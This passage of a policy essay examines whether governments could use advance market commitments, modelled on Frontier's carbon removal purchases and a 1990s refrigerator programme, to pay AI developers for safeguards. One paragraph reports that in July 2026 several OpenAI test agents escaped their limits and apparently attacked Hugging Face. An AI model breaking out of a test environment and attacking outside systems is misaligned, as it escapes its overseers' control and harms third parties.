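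Each company decides how much to spend in a year, and Frontier adds up the amounts. Frontier's staff and a network of more than 60 outside reviewers examine the suppliers that apply, and Frontier arranges contracts between the chosen suppliers and the buyers. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* gives no price or number of tons, because Frontier wants to buy what looks best for the long term rather than what is cheap today. A carbon removal company therefore knows only that there is a budget, and can't work out what it would earn as a vaccine maker could from the terms of the pneumococcal fund.

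Frontier spends this budget in two ways. A young company can apply for a prepurchase, in which the buyers pay roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million before it has removed anything. If the company fails, the buyers have lost their money, so a prepurchase works much like push funding. Most of the spending goes through offtake agreements, typically worth $10 million to $50 million, under which the buyers pay only for tons delivered. Frontier's *Apply* sets out what a supplier should have ready for each:

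| | Prepurchase | Offtake agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the method works | Laboratory data | A small pilot in real conditions |
| Measurement | An outline of the approach and its risks | A full protocol, and talks with a body that can issue credits |
| Cost | A basic engineering estimate | A detailed model, and a price the firm can hold to for several years |
| Delivery | First tons within one to two years | At least 10,000 tons within five years |

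Frontier reviews each track separately, so a prepurchase does not lead automatically to an offtake agreement. The supplier has to build its pilot, collect the missing data and persuade Frontier again. Planetary, which adds dissolved alkaline minerals to seawater, had already delivered verified tons of carbon removal from a pilot when Frontier's buyers signed an offtake agreement with it in 2025.

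### Inside an offtake agreement

*Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template* (Bebbington, 2024) describes a contract that the parties sign early, often before the supplier has its permits or final engineering designs. The contract lists these open points as conditions, and once the supplier has met them, the buyers must pay a fixed price for every ton that fits the agreed description, up to the agreed volume. The buyers can leave only in a few circumstances, such as when the supplier misses a final deadline, delivers less than a minimum quantity or becomes insolvent. Lenders usually release money for construction after the supplier has met the conditions, because they then know that someone will pay for the tons.

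Frontier's offtake agreements address the hold-up problem for investment in a plant, but not for the research that precedes it. A team that has spent years in the laboratory comes to Frontier with no promised price and few other potential buyers. Prepurchases and grants partly reduce this problem, which may be why Frontier needs them.

The contract is lenient towards suppliers. They can deliver late or deliver less than promised, and if the project fails, neither side normally owes damages. The vaccine pilot, by contrast, was stricter with suppliers than with buyers. Frontier can be lenient because a buyer who receives no carbon removal pays nothing and suffers little harm. Bebbington expects penalties to become more common if governments start to fine companies that lack the removals they need.

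Frontier monitors suppliers before they deliver. Arbor, a Californian company that burns gas made from waste wood and stores the carbon dioxide, signed a $41 million offtake agreement in 2025 for a plant due to open in 2028. Bebbington told Latitude Media that Arbor has to meet technical milestones before the plant opens.

### How Frontier chooses suppliers

Frontier publishes eight criteria. A method must store carbon for more than 1,000 years, avoid competing for farmland, and have a path to costing less than $100 a ton and to removing more than half a billion tons a year. It must remove more carbon than it emits and achieve removal that would not have happened anyway. The last two criteria concern safety and whether anyone can verify the result.

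Meeting Frontier's criteria does not guarantee a sale. Frontier also considers whether the team can deliver, whether the purchase would diversify its portfolio, and whether buying now would help the supplier and the wider field progress faster. The experts need this discretion because "a path to" $100 a ton is a forecast. Frontier itself estimates that direct air capture, which uses machines to pull carbon dioxide out of the air, will cost $200 to $300 a ton at scale, yet its buyers signed offtake agreements for it in 2023 and 2025. Either Frontier has become more pessimistic or it treats the $100 figure as a guide.

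Discretion helps when the target is distant, because reviewers can decline to buy something useless that fits the written description. But Frontier may also buy nothing from a firm that has met every listed criterion, and the firm cannot point to a rule that Frontier has broken.

### How a ton becomes a payment

Because no customer uses the product, buyers rely on measurement to confirm that the carbon was removed. Before the first delivery, they approve a protocol that sets the requirements for measuring the removal, and an outside credit issuer that checks the supplier's figures against the protocol. The supplier then runs the project and reports its data. If the figures meet the protocol's requirements, the issuer lists the credits on a public registry. The buyers owe money only once they have received these credits and the supplier's certificate that the removal is complete.

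Bebbington's guide does not say who pays the issuer. The omission is serious because a supplier that pays for its own verification would prefer a generous issuer. The buyers' right to approve the issuer offers some protection, but a company keen to announce progress on its climate target may not want a very strict count either. Older kinds of carbon credit suffered badly from weak checking. *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) cites a large literature on systemic quality problems in the most common ones. A coalition buying frontier AI would also have to decide who pays its assessor.

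Some methods are fairly easy to check. A firm that pumps carbon dioxide underground can put a meter on the pipe. Open-system methods, which work in fields, rivers or the sea, have no single point where the carbon can be metered. In Planetary's method, added minerals convert carbon dioxide dissolved in the water into bicarbonate, which stays in the ocean for thousands of years. The water can then absorb more carbon dioxide from the air. Nobody can measure that last step across a moving ocean, so Planetary uses sensors near the outfall and a computer model of what happens beyond it. It dissolves the minerals before releasing them, which removes uncertainty about when and where they dissolve.

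Buyers therefore pay for a ton that is partly calculated. Johnstone and colleagues find that significant uncertainty remains about both ocean alkalinity and enhanced weathering, in which farmers spread crushed rock on their fields and rainwater reacts with it. Frontier discounts the volume to account for this uncertainty. If a supplier expects to remove 100 tons but the measurement could be 20 per cent too high, it might sell only 80. But the discount is also a judgement, and it would be too small if the model were wrong in a way nobody had anticipated.

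Protocols also change during a contract as the science improves. Any party to the contract, or the issuer, can propose a change. The buyers can approve the issuer's proposals without the supplier, but any other change needs agreement between the buyers and the supplier. The price per ton and the contracted quantity stay the same, so a supplier may earn less for the same work because fewer tons count under a stricter protocol. Frontier accepts this because a fixed protocol would soon be out of date.

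### Prices in the contracts

In August 2025, Frontier (2025) announced that its buyers would pay Planetary $31.3 million for 115,211 tons between 2026 and 2030, or about $272 a ton. In November, Frontier (2025) announced a $41 million purchase of 96,000 tons, at about $427 a ton, from Reverion, a German company whose fuel cells turn biogas into electricity and capture the carbon dioxide.

Other contracts allow a comparison over time. Frontier (2023) first signed with Charm Industrial, which stores carbon from plant waste underground. Later that year Frontier (2023) added two direct air capture firms, and the next year Frontier (2024) signed with CO280, which works at paper mills, and CREW, which treats wastewater. The following March, Frontier (2025) signed with Eion, which sells enhanced weathering. The most recent supplier in the table is 44.01, an Omani company that turns carbon dioxide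 into rock underground. *Oman’s 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals* (Gulam, 2026) reports its contract.

| Date | Supplier | Payment | Tons | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Charm Industrial | $53m | 112,000 | $473 |
| November 2023 | CarbonCapture and Heirloom | $47m | 72,000 | $653 |
| December 2024 | CO280 and CREW | $80m | 296,378 | $270 |
| March 2025 | Eion | $33m | 78,707 | $419 |
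| August 2025 | Planetary | $31.3m | 115,211 | $272 |
| November 2025 | Reverion | $41m | 96,000 | $427 |
| October 2026 | 44.01 | $11.7m | 20,932 | $559 |

There is no sign that carbon removal prices are falling steadily. Comparing Frontier's purchases over time gives only a rough picture, because it keeps buying the first commercial tons of new methods, and first plants are expensive. But prices for the same method have not fallen much either. Johnstone and colleagues compare average prices across the whole market in 2024 and 2025 for ten newer methods, and seven became more expensive. Direct air capture rose from $315 to $593 a ton, while ocean alkalinity and similar methods fell from $451 to $279. These averages rest on very few public prices, which may not reflect costs because some suppliers sell at a loss and cover it with other funding. Still, there is little evidence that advance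 purchases have already made carbon removal cheaper.

### Tons contracted and tons delivered

Seven of Frontier's suppliers delivered about 23,000 tons in 2025, roughly twice as much as the year before, and Frontier expects more than 50,000 tons in 2026. A news item on a Jamaica Stock Exchange website puts the total under contract at 1.8 million tons. That figure looks plausible, because DT Next reports purchase commitments of more than $600 million, which would make the average price about $330 a ton. If it is right, the 2025 deliveries were little more than 1 per cent of the tons ordered.

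Many of the contracts run until 2030, so a low figure was to be expected. But Frontier's *annual update 2025* (2026), its January letter to buyers, also reports that many companies delivered late or delivered less than they had agreed. Equipment performed worse as it got bigger, storage sites opened late, and registries took longer than planned to verify tons. The letter does not name the companies or say whether buyers cancelled any contracts, which makes it hard to judge how well the experts choose. Bebbington has said that some of the technologies will fail. One well-known failure in the wider market is Running Tide, a marine carbon removal company that shut down in 2024. American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026) describes the shutdown as a worry for investors in ocean methods.

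Construction is a better sign. In 2025, Frontier's suppliers began building plants that could remove 1.4 million tons a year, more than double the capacity they had started building in 2024. If these plants work, deliveries will be about 60 times higher.

The rest of the market looks similar. Johnstone and colleagues count 30.2 million tons contracted in 2025 for the newer methods and 1.2 million tons issued as credits. For direct air capture, buyers contracted about 1.1 million tons over 2024 and 2025, and suppliers received credits for 1,801 tons.

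*Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) reports that biochar, a kind of charcoal that farmers can mix into soil, made up 80 per cent of the tons delivered in 2025. Frontier excludes biochar as not meeting its criteria. Buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier account for 17 per cent of contracted tons but 90 per cent of delivered ones. Frontier deliberately chose harder methods that might grow larger, so judging it on tons alone would be unfair. The case for Frontier therefore depends on what happens in the 2030s.

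Frontier also points out that the field has grown from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds, and that more than 350 new corporate buyers have appeared. It is unclear how much of this growth Frontier caused, because a much bigger buyer was active at the same time.

### Microsoft's pause

By April 2026 Microsoft had bought 78.5 per cent of all the tons of carbon removal in Rink's records. It bought alone, through its own contracts, and had never promised suppliers that it would buy a set total.

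That month, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft staff were telling developers that purchases were on hold. In one case, staff gave financial reasons. Three days later, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It’s Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026), the company's sustainability chief said the programme had not ended, but she did not say that buying would continue at the same rate. Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reported that at least three developers lost contracts they were still negotiating.

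Microsoft has bought carbon removal since then, agreeing in June to take nearly 37,000 tons from Alt Carbon, an Indian company (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). But in the first quarter of the year it had signed a single agreement for 1 million tons, according to Decarbonfuse's *carbon removal posts record q1 in 2026*, so the June purchase does not show that Microsoft is buying at its earlier scale again.

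Developers with signed contracts are in a much better position than those without. Microsoft has committed to buying tens of millions of tons that suppliers have yet to deliver, and Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) quotes an industry representative who expects these deals to support the market for several years. The firms that suffered had invested on the assumption that Microsoft would keep buying. This is a good argument for governments to make binding commitments to buy safer AI rather than merely announce that they intend to.

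Purchases by companies other than Microsoft and Frontier's members rose by an average of 151 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, although from a very low base. Rink thinks no group of buyers can replace Microsoft quickly.

### Governments as buyers

Governments need steel and cement for roads and buildings, and some have pledged to buy low-emission versions. They have no similar use for carbon removal, so a government that buys it is paying for a public good and must justify the spending on that basis in each budget.

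The US Department of Energy opened a $35 million purchase prize for carbon removal in 2023 and chose 24 semifinalists the following year. Winners were to receive government offtake agreements. The Trump administration has since cut support for carbon removal, and it is unclear whether the department will complete the purchases. At $300 a ton, the full $35 million would buy fewer than 120,000 tons.

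Sweden and Denmark hold auctions in which projects bid for the subsidy they need, and the state pays the winners for each ton they store. In January 2025 Sweden awarded Stockholm Exergi, an energy company, up to 20 billion kronor over 15 years for capturing carbon dioxide at a plant that burns wood waste. Stockholm Exergi started building later that year. It also sells to Frontier's members, and in 2026 the City of Stockholm bought removals from it. *Stockholm shows the way* (Selén, 2026) presents the city's purchase as a model for other public buyers. In Denmark, the energy company Ørsted combined money from a state fund with a sale to Microsoft of up to 2.7 million tons over 11 years, which ThePrint describes as the largest such deal at the time.

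In both countries the state and private buyers share the cost of a plant. This spreads the risk, but a project can lose one of its two sources of money. An auction is closer to the open offer in the vaccine pilot than Frontier's method is, because the rules are public and any eligible project can bid. But it favours large plants with known costs, and a company with a new idea would struggle to win one.

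The European Commission has tried organising private buyers instead. The Brussels Times' *€120m pledged for carbon removal in EU-backed private sector push* reports that the Commission's buyers' club brought together 24 companies, with signed and planned agreements worth more than €120 million for over 390,000 tons of carbon removal. Some of the projects also have public grants, but the purchases are voluntary.

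### The rule on long-term demand

In June 2026 Frontier announced that every new deal must have "a clear line of sight" to lasting demand. By the time a contract ends, the supplier should be able to sell to a buyer legally required to purchase carbon removal, to an industry whose regulations include it, or to a government. Frontier will favour places that have passed such laws or probably will.

With this rule, Frontier in effect concedes that voluntary buyers cannot sustain the market alone. At $100 a ton, a price few suppliers have reached, $1.8 billion would buy 18 million tons, but Frontier wants each method to be capable of removing at least 500 million tons a year. It estimates that the market will need hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2050 and expects most of this to come from public policy.

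The vaccine fund also relied on GAVI's ordinary budget, but GAVI was already buying vaccines, whereas Frontier is asking suppliers to plan for laws that may never pass. WRI's *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* argues that lasting demand needs government policy. Rink lists progress in Europe, Japan and Canada but doubts that policy will replace Microsoft's purchases before 2029.

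Frontier and governments also risk waiting for each other. Frontier observes that governments prefer technologies that others have already proven, yet it now favors projects in places where governments have already acted. A promising method in a country with no climate policy could therefore get support from neither. Frontier has kept some money for early-stage work everywhere, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

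Governments buying AI would start from a stronger position than buyers of carbon removal, because they use the product and will continue to need it. Their difficulty would be keeping safety requirements attached to those purchases.

### Where this departs from the vaccine fund

Frontier's buyers are private companies, so they could agree on a fund without legislation, and they can accept failures that a minister would have to defend in public. They can also lose interest. Meta helped found Frontier and took part in the 2023 contracts, but Frontier did not name it among the buyers for the Planetary contract two years later. The donors to the pneumococcal fund, by contrast, were legally bound to pay what they had pledged.

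The more important difference is that Frontier's experts pick the suppliers. Frontier says that an advance market commitment can create demand without choosing the winning technologies in advance, which is true of its original budget but not of its individual contracts. It is now moving further from an open offer, with plans for only 10 to 15 large deals lasting eight to ten years each. A government coalition that copied this would choose a few AI developers and leave out others that met the same standard, making it hard to argue that those others should try to meet it.

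Frontier also revises what it will buy as it learns. Its 2026 application page lists biogas with carbon capture among the approaches it has stopped considering or never considered, only months after its buyers signed the $41 million contract with Reverion for a biogas method. Reverion's fuel cells may be different enough not to be excluded. The change should not affect Reverion's sales, because its contract has a fixed price and an agreed project description, but a company that began developing something similar after seeing the deal has no such protection.

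## Which part of AI safety lacks a buyer

Frontier AI already has plenty of buyers, and developers will build the next model without a government promising to buy it. To improve safety, an AMC would have to supply missing demand for something narrower than AI itself.

Governments could promise to buy new hardware, as Britain has done. They could promise to buy assurance tools, which two researchers proposed in some detail in 2024. Or they could pay for safer behavior from developers who already have customers. The closest precedent for this last option is an American refrigerator competition from the 1990s.

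### Britain's promise to buy new chips

The UK government (2025) announced an AMC for AI chips in a ministerial letter on 20 November. The government would act as a "first customer" and spend up to £100 million, subject to due diligence, on chips for public supercomputers once companies had reached a performance benchmark. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (UK government, 2026), published in June, raised the sum to £150 million and specified inference chips, which run finished models rather than train new ones. The chips will go into a new £750 million supercomputer for researchers, small companies and public bodies. Another £250 million will buy more specialised chips later, and the remaining £350 million will pay for the data centre and for hardware from established vendors.

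Ministers intended to award the £150 million in the summer of 2026. At the end of July, DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the science department to possible host sites, still gave that date and said operation would start in early 2028. It is unclear who bid, what the benchmark was, or whether the government has chosen anyone. In November the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced that the state had invested in Fractile, a British company developing inference chips, but did not mention the AMC. If Fractile is a bidder, the government would be judging a company it partly owns.

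Chip start-ups mainly lack a first customer. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, the government says the aim is to help them "win customers alongside established vendors". It is less obvious that they lack money. Fractile's latest funding round was worth more than £500 million, over three times the size of the AMC. Verdict reports in *UK chip startup OLIX lands $312m to scale frontier inference* that OLIX, another British inference chip company, raised $312 million and hopes to give its first customers access in the second half of 2027. Investors may have paid more because they expected governments to buy, so these sums do not prove that the promise was unnecessary. But a company with such backers can finish its chip without the British government and sell to data centres around the world, so hold-up is a small problem here. The government mainly offers proof that a new chip works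 in a real system, which other customers will want to see before they order.

The British scheme is only loosely an AMC, because the government will pick its suppliers through procurement instead of making an open offer. A company that reaches the same benchmark a year later would have to compete for the next contract.

The choice may also favour domestic firms. The UK government's press release for the plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, says the money is for chips from "innovative startups and British firms". RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) points out that this phrase could describe one group or two. The EU's semiconductor partnership, Chips JU, is more explicit, offering €70 million to a group of European buyers for systems from EU suppliers. The buyers take only systems that have already passed comparative tests on a shared platform. Testing before purchase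 is sensible, and a coalition could copy it. But if every ally wants to support its own chip companies, hardware is a poor choice for a first joint purchase.

The British AMC rewards chip performance, preferably from British chips, and does nothing for model safety. A model that helps someone plan an attack runs just as fast on a new inference chip as one that refuses. The government is planning hardware security work separately from the purchase. It will spend £18 million on research into problems such as memory flaws, which attackers use to take over a computer, and it wants to build on CHERI, a British design that blocks whole classes of these attacks inside the processor. The security standards in DSIT's notice apply to the organisation that hosts the supercomputer, so they cover things like access control and staff training.

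The government could still make protection against memory flaws a condition of the £250 million purchase. Fewer start-ups would qualify, and the condition would protect computers rather than the people a model might harm. But the government would be using a purchase it is making anyway to get something that ordinary chip buyers have been slow to demand.

### Pull funding for assurance tools

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways define assurance tools broadly to include techniques for keeping a model aligned with its developer's goals, security for models and the computers they run on, auditing tools, risk management systems, and ways to identify AI-generated content and AI agents. Some are early products and others do not exist yet. Companies hesitate to develop them because they don't know what future regulation will require or which tools buyers will want, and because they would have to pay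 for research while demand is still weak.

The two researchers therefore want the British government to put £50 million into pull mechanisms and to ask private donors to add to it. A donor might contribute at least £500,000 to a £1 million prize. They would also spend £10 million on seed grants, which are push funding, and give researchers free use of public computers. A separate study would determine whether a prize, an AMC or milestone payments best suit a given tool. It makes sense to do this study first, since a tool that needs a scientific breakthrough differs from one that works in a laboratory and needs customers.

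The main example is a £10 million prize for privacy-preserving auditing. An outside auditor often has to take a developer's word because the developer will not hand over its model or training data. With the right mathematics, the developer could prove a claim, for example that the training data contains no sensitive information, without revealing anything else. Auditors could then check such claims with much less access to trade secrets.

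An AMC version would pay for the use of a tool rather than its invention. It might add £100,000 to the price of each audit that used a qualifying tool, so the same £10 million would support 100 audits. If the tool were too slow or awkward, auditors would avoid it and the money would stay in the fund.

This market test depends on who chooses the tool. A health ministry that pays part of a vaccine's price wants the vaccine to work, but a developer that pays for its own audit may prefer the tool that finds the fewest problems. A subsidy for each audit would then reward the makers of weak tools. The government should therefore be the user, or at least choose the auditor, because an agency deciding whether to rely on a model has good reason to want a tool that finds faults.

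Britain already buys some testing in this way. In its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, DSIT told companies that it was considering a framework of about £19.5 million for outside suppliers, including those that evaluate frontier models. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, would use the results itself. But this would be an ordinary purchase of services that companies can already provide, and would offer little to a firm that has to spend several years inventing a tool.

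The government's nearest step towards the 2024 proposal came on 31 August 2026, when it launched the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The scheme opened with four competitions. One, developed with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for ways to test the security and resilience of AI agents, according to Eastern Eye's *British AI start-ups are being offered a route into government*. The other three concern health service productivity, cheaper computing, and data links for the armed forces.

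The scheme is partly push funding, because the government can pay companies in advance, which helps small firms with little cash. Sovereign AI, the government programme that runs the scheme, restricts it to start-ups and small businesses registered in Britain. These companies keep the intellectual property and can sell the result elsewhere. The government calls itself an early customer, but its published terms do not commit it to buying a set quantity of any tool that works. A company that builds a good test for AI agents may finish its contract and still have to look for its first regular buyer.

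Neither of the scheme's first two contracts is for assurance tools. The Budget in late October added £80 million to the scheme, and in December the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the winners. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that Arondite received £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between models from different suppliers, and Doubleword received £2 million to make models cheaper to run. More awards will follow, and the competition on AI agents may yet produce one for assurance.

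Forecasts of a large market make the need for public money less clear. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite an estimate by Juniper Ventures that sales of assurance tools will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, more than doubling every year. If investors believed this estimate, they would fund the tools without help, and an AMC would mostly pay for work that would have happened anyway. The estimate is probably much too high, or at least depends on governments making testing compulsory. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expect regulation to create a good part of the demand, as emissions standards did for clean technology, and they propose a three-year path to mandatory standards alongside the pull funding.

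The case for an AMC here is fairly good but limited. An AMC suits tools that regulators or public buyers will need before private demand can fund their invention. Unless a rule or a regular public budget follows it, the coalition could pay for an excellent auditing tool that falls out of use when the fund runs out. Frontier is now trying to avoid this danger in carbon removal.

### When the product exists but the safety does not

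Frontier models are already on sale, so a coalition would want their developers to make an existing product safer rather than create a new one. The models are less safe than they could be because customers would not pay enough extra for more safety.

AI safety lacks a buyer where the benefit goes mostly to people who are not customers. Customers already pay for some kinds of safety, such as accurate answers for a hospital or private client records for a bank. Developers that fail at these lose business, so a government buyer has little to add there.

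| Safety measure | Who mainly benefits | Would ordinary customers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false answers | The customer | Yes |
| Keeping the customer's data private | The customer and its clients | Usually |
| Protecting the model against theft | The developer and the public | Only in part |
| Refusing to help with weapons | The public | Hardly at all |
| Containing AI agents during the developer's own tests | Anyone the agents might reach | No |

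An incident in July 2026 shows why the last row matters. Several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the minister for AI about it in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. The agents were still in a test, so the harm did not depend on anyone buying or using the finished product. To address harm of this kind, the criteria would have to cover how the developer works before it has anything to sell.

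A buyer can help when a safeguard would benefit people as a whole but lose the developer money. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 20 a year. Customers would pay 8 more for a model that had it, and everyone else would gain 50 from the lower risk. The developer would lose 12 by adding the safeguard, so it leaves it out, even though people as a whole would be 38 better off. A top-up of more than 12 from the buyer would make the safeguard profitable.

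Let c be the cost of the safeguard, b the extra amount customers would pay for it, and e the benefit to everyone else. A buyer can do some good by topping up what customers pay when b < c < b + e, and the top-up has to exceed c − b. If b > c, the developer would have added the safeguard without the top-up. The coalition will find it hard to tell these cases apart, because only the developer knows its costs well and it has an incentive to exaggerate them.

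The calculation also supports buying jointly. Suppose the benefit of 50 is spread equally over five countries. A government acting only for its own citizens would gain 10, so it would not pay the full price of 12. Two governments splitting the price would each pay 6 and gain 10. Preventing a harm that crosses borders can therefore be worth the price to a group even when it isn't worth it to any member alone. The other three countries would gain without paying, so they would have reason to stay out even though the two buyers would have reason to bring them in.

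### The refrigerator that utilities paid for

American electricity companies dealt with a similar gap in the early 1990s. Nearly every household already had a refrigerator, but manufacturers had little reason to cut its electricity use much below the legal limit because buyers cared more about price, size and features. The electricity companies wanted larger savings, which could be cheaper for them than building another power station. Twenty-four of them pooled about $30 million in the Super Efficient Refrigerator Program and offered all of it to a single manufacturer.

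To win, a company had to make a refrigerator that used at least 25 per cent less electricity than the 1993 federal standard allowed. The refrigerator also had to work without chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. The programme received 14 bids. Whirlpool and Frigidaire reached the final round, and Whirlpool won in 1993.

The electricity companies paid Whirlpool a top-up for each refrigerator it sold in the areas they served, while the household paid the shop as usual. Whirlpool planned to sell about 250,000, so the top-up came to roughly $120 each. Because the payment depended on sales, Whirlpool had to make a refrigerator that people would want to buy and that did well in a laboratory test.

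Whirlpool met the technical target. Its first model used about 30 per cent less electricity than the standard allowed, and later ones used about 40 per cent less. But it sold well under the planned number because it had put the technology into large side-by-side models, which cost more than most households wanted to spend. Whirlpool never collected the full $30 million. The electricity companies saved less power than they had hoped, but they did not pay for unsold refrigerators.

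The programme may have mattered more through its influence on later regulation. In 1997 the US government adopted a standard that, from 2001, cut permitted electricity use by about 30 per cent, close to what Whirlpool's first model had achieved. An industry will find it harder to call a standard impossible when one of its largest members already sells a product that meets it. The programme's share of the credit is uncertain, because the government was already tightening the limits before the programme began.

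This is a closer precedent for frontier AI than the vaccine fund, because the electricity companies paid a profitable manufacturer to improve something it already sold, and for benefits that went partly to other people. But the comparison fails in important ways, because anyone can measure a refrigerator's electricity use with a standard test, and the household sees part of the benefit on its own bill. An agency that buys a well-tested model may notice no difference.

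If a quarter of households buy an efficient refrigerator, the country gets about a quarter of the possible saving. But public safety may not rise in proportion to sales from AI developers that guard their models well, because a thief will go for the model with the weakest protection. The coalition would need most of the leading developers to qualify, so it should reject the rule that gave all the money to one winner and keep its offer open to every developer that meets the criteria.

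### Why not regulate instead?

If the problem is that developers put people who are not their customers at risk, the usual remedy is to forbid the conduct or make the developer pay for the damage. Unlike a government purchase, regulation covers developers that have no interest in government contracts. It also puts the cost on the developer and its customers, whereas a top-up would have taxpayers pay a rich company to stop endangering them. Worse, a developer that expects to be paid for adding a safeguard later has a reason to delay it.

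Liability gives the developer a financial reason to add the safeguard. In the earlier example, the safeguard costs 20 and prevents expected harm of 50. If the developer had to pay for half of that harm, adding the safeguard would save it 25 and earn it another 8 from customers, for a total gain of 33. No official would have to specify the safeguard. The developer would look for the cheapest way to avoid the harm, and it probably knows more about this than anyone in government.

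But victims may be unable to prove which model contributed to an attack, and a disaster could cost far more than the developer owns. If the developer therefore expected to pay only a fifth of the harm, it would save 10 and earn 8, and would again leave the safeguard out. Liability is therefore weakest for the rare and very large harms that worry governments most. Regulation does not depend on the developer's ability to pay, but lawmakers must first agree on it and officials must enforce it.

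Supporters of purchasing reply that a government can change what it buys sooner than it can change the law. This argument is strongest where a government already buys AI and can attach a purchase condition to the next contract, which ministers can often do within their existing powers. It is weaker for an AMC that needs new money. Britain's chip scheme involved only one country and fairly measurable goods, yet the government had still not awarded the contract eight months after the announcement. A coalition that had to agree on safety criteria, find the money and pass legislation could easily take as long as a regulator would.

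The other reply is that a buyer can ask for more than the law requires. A legal minimum has to be one that every company it covers can reasonably meet, and a developer gains nothing from exceeding it. A coalition can set its criteria at the level of the most careful developers and pay others to catch up. If several can do so at a tolerable cost, lawmakers have much better evidence for raising the minimum. The refrigerator programme suggests that this can work, although appliance regulation was already well established and frontier AI regulation is not.

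Buying could also delay regulation. A developer with a certificate from the coalition might tell lawmakers that the problem is solved, and ministers who had spent money on the scheme would be tempted to agree. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways want safety standards in public procurement while the government prepares mandatory ones, which would apply only where the risks are significant. It seems right for the coalition to work in a similar way, paying for safeguards only until the law requires them.

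Purchasing influences only developers that choose to take part. Careless developers have the strongest reason to turn the contract down, because they would have to change much more to qualify than careful developers, who already meet most of the criteria.

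## Whether governments buy enough AI to change developers' behaviour

A developer will turn down the coalition's contract if changing its practices costs more than the contract is worth. Figures for what a developer earns are now fairly good because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before a planned share sale. Governments publish much less about what they pay for AI models.

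### What governments spend and what a developer earns

Public AI budgets usually cover consultancy, cloud computing and hardware as well as access to models. Model access is the only one of these sales that a frontier developer could lose directly by failing to meet the purchase criteria. The British and EU schemes for chips, testing services and supporting software do not pay for model access. It is unclear how much the European Commission and the 27 national governments together spend on frontier models.

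The clearest American figures come from the Defense Department. In the summer of 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or at most $800 million in total. The work included building prototypes as well as supplying models.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, but this figure is less certain because it comes from Bloomberg, not the prospectus. If it is right, Anthropic's revenue is running at about $67 billion a year.

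Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that no customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which on these figures is about $3.3 billion. Total government spending could still be higher, because Anthropic may count each agency as a separate customer. An agency can also buy Claude through Amazon or Google and record the payment as cloud spending. About 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in those months came through cloud providers, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

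If a coalition spent $2 billion a year on Claude, its spending would make up about 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter growth at 45 per cent, or about $5.2 billion. If the coalition stopped buying, growth from other customers at that pace would replace its spending in about nine days.

A government contract can influence a developer even if it is a small part of the developer's business. The developer has to compare the value of the contract with the cost of meeting the criteria, and for some criteria that cost depends little on how much it sells to other customers.

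### When compliance pays

Let S be the yearly sales that a developer would lose by not complying, m its profit margin on them, T any top-up, G its gains with other customers, and C the yearly cost of compliance. The developer complies if

mS + T + G > C.

A contract that brings in $2 billion of sales a year at a margin of 50 per cent yields $1 billion in profit. Without a top-up or other gains, it can therefore justify at most $1 billion a year in compliance costs. The $2 billion figure is illustrative and probably generous for model access today.

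The margin is more realistic. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure took 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, leaving 45 per cent. Some of that computing presumably went into training new models, which costs no more when another agency signs up, so the margin on extra sales could be somewhat higher before staff costs and the cloud provider's share. Mowshowitz also gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for the third quarter, but this is too low for estimating the margin on extra sales because it deducts costs the company would have anyway.

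A billion dollars would pay for a great deal of testing, though strong protection against theft could cost much more.

Unlike these costs, the cost of a delayed release grows with the developer's whole business. Suppose a new model adds $1 billion a month to sales, a cautious figure for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. At a 50 per cent margin, each month of delay costs $500 million. The table assumes that the other criteria cost $400 million a year and that the United States accounts for $1.4 billion of the coalition's $2 billion. All the sums are illustrative.

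| Coalition and criteria | Profit on coalition sales | Cost of compliance | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the US, no delay | $1,000m | $400m | $600m |
| Without the US, no delay | $300m | $400m | −$100m |
| With the US, two months' delay a year | $1,000m | $1,400m | −$400m |
| Without the US, two months' delay a year | $300m | $1,400m | −$1,100m |

If the United States took part, the developer would accept up to about five weeks of delay a year. Without it, the other governments' purchases alone would not cover the cost of meeting even the cheaper criteria, but a top-up of just over $100 million would cover the shortfall.

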